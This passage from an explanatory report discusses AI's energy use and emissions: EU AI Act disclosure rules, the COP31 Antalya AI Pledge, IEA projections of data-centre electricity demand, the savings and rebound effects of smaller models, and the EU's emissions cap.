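The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this to regulators on request but need not publish it, so customers and outside researchers may never see it. Morand and colleagues want developers to publish a standard table with the training time, the type and number of chips, how hard the chips worked, and the location and efficiency of the data centre, so that anyone could repeat the calculation. The IEA also wants companies to disclose more, so that grid operators can forecast demand better. Regular figures on both model use and energy consumption would also help to measure rebound.

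Countries launched the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge at COP31, the UN climate conference in Türkiye in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *COP31 pushes industrial electrification, responsible AI as climate priorities* (2026) lists it with two sister initiatives, on clean technology and green industry. The pledge asks countries to support AI while ensuring that its power is sustainable, according to The Irish Times' *AI arrives at Cop31 as both climate ally and climate problem* (2026). Global Issues' *COP31 enters decisive week as climate talks face political test and AI* (2026) reports that it had 80 endorsements and 271 commitments by 16 November. The number of commitments is a poor guide to carbon emissions, and negotiators at the conference were deadlocked over fossil fuels.

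Clean power can do a lot to limit emissions, but it has to be added quickly. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. To keep their emissions level, the carbon intensity of that electricity would have to fall by two thirds in five years. The IEA expects the carbon intensity of the world's grids to fall by 3.6% a year in the near term, which would amount to only 17% over five years. The clean power also has to be new, a condition that applies to Meta's renewable contracts too. Joshi similarly objects that companies divert batteries, turbines and grid capacity from the wider energy transition.

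Smaller models save the most energy when they replace a large general-purpose model doing a narrow job. Luccioni and colleagues, whose measurements Varoquaux and colleagues reproduce, found that general-purpose models use more energy per query than models trained for a single task. But simple text queries already use little energy, so the larger savings would have to come from reasoning, video and agents, where a small model is more likely to fail or need extra attempts. If a smaller model makes each task cheaper, people may use it more.

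A cap on emissions from power stations limits total emissions, which no remedy in the table does. The European Union already has such a cap. Under it, extra demand from data centres raises the price of emission permits, and other companies have to emit less. This works only if governments do not loosen the cap when electricity gets expensive, and the EU cap does not cover chips made or models run outside the EU.
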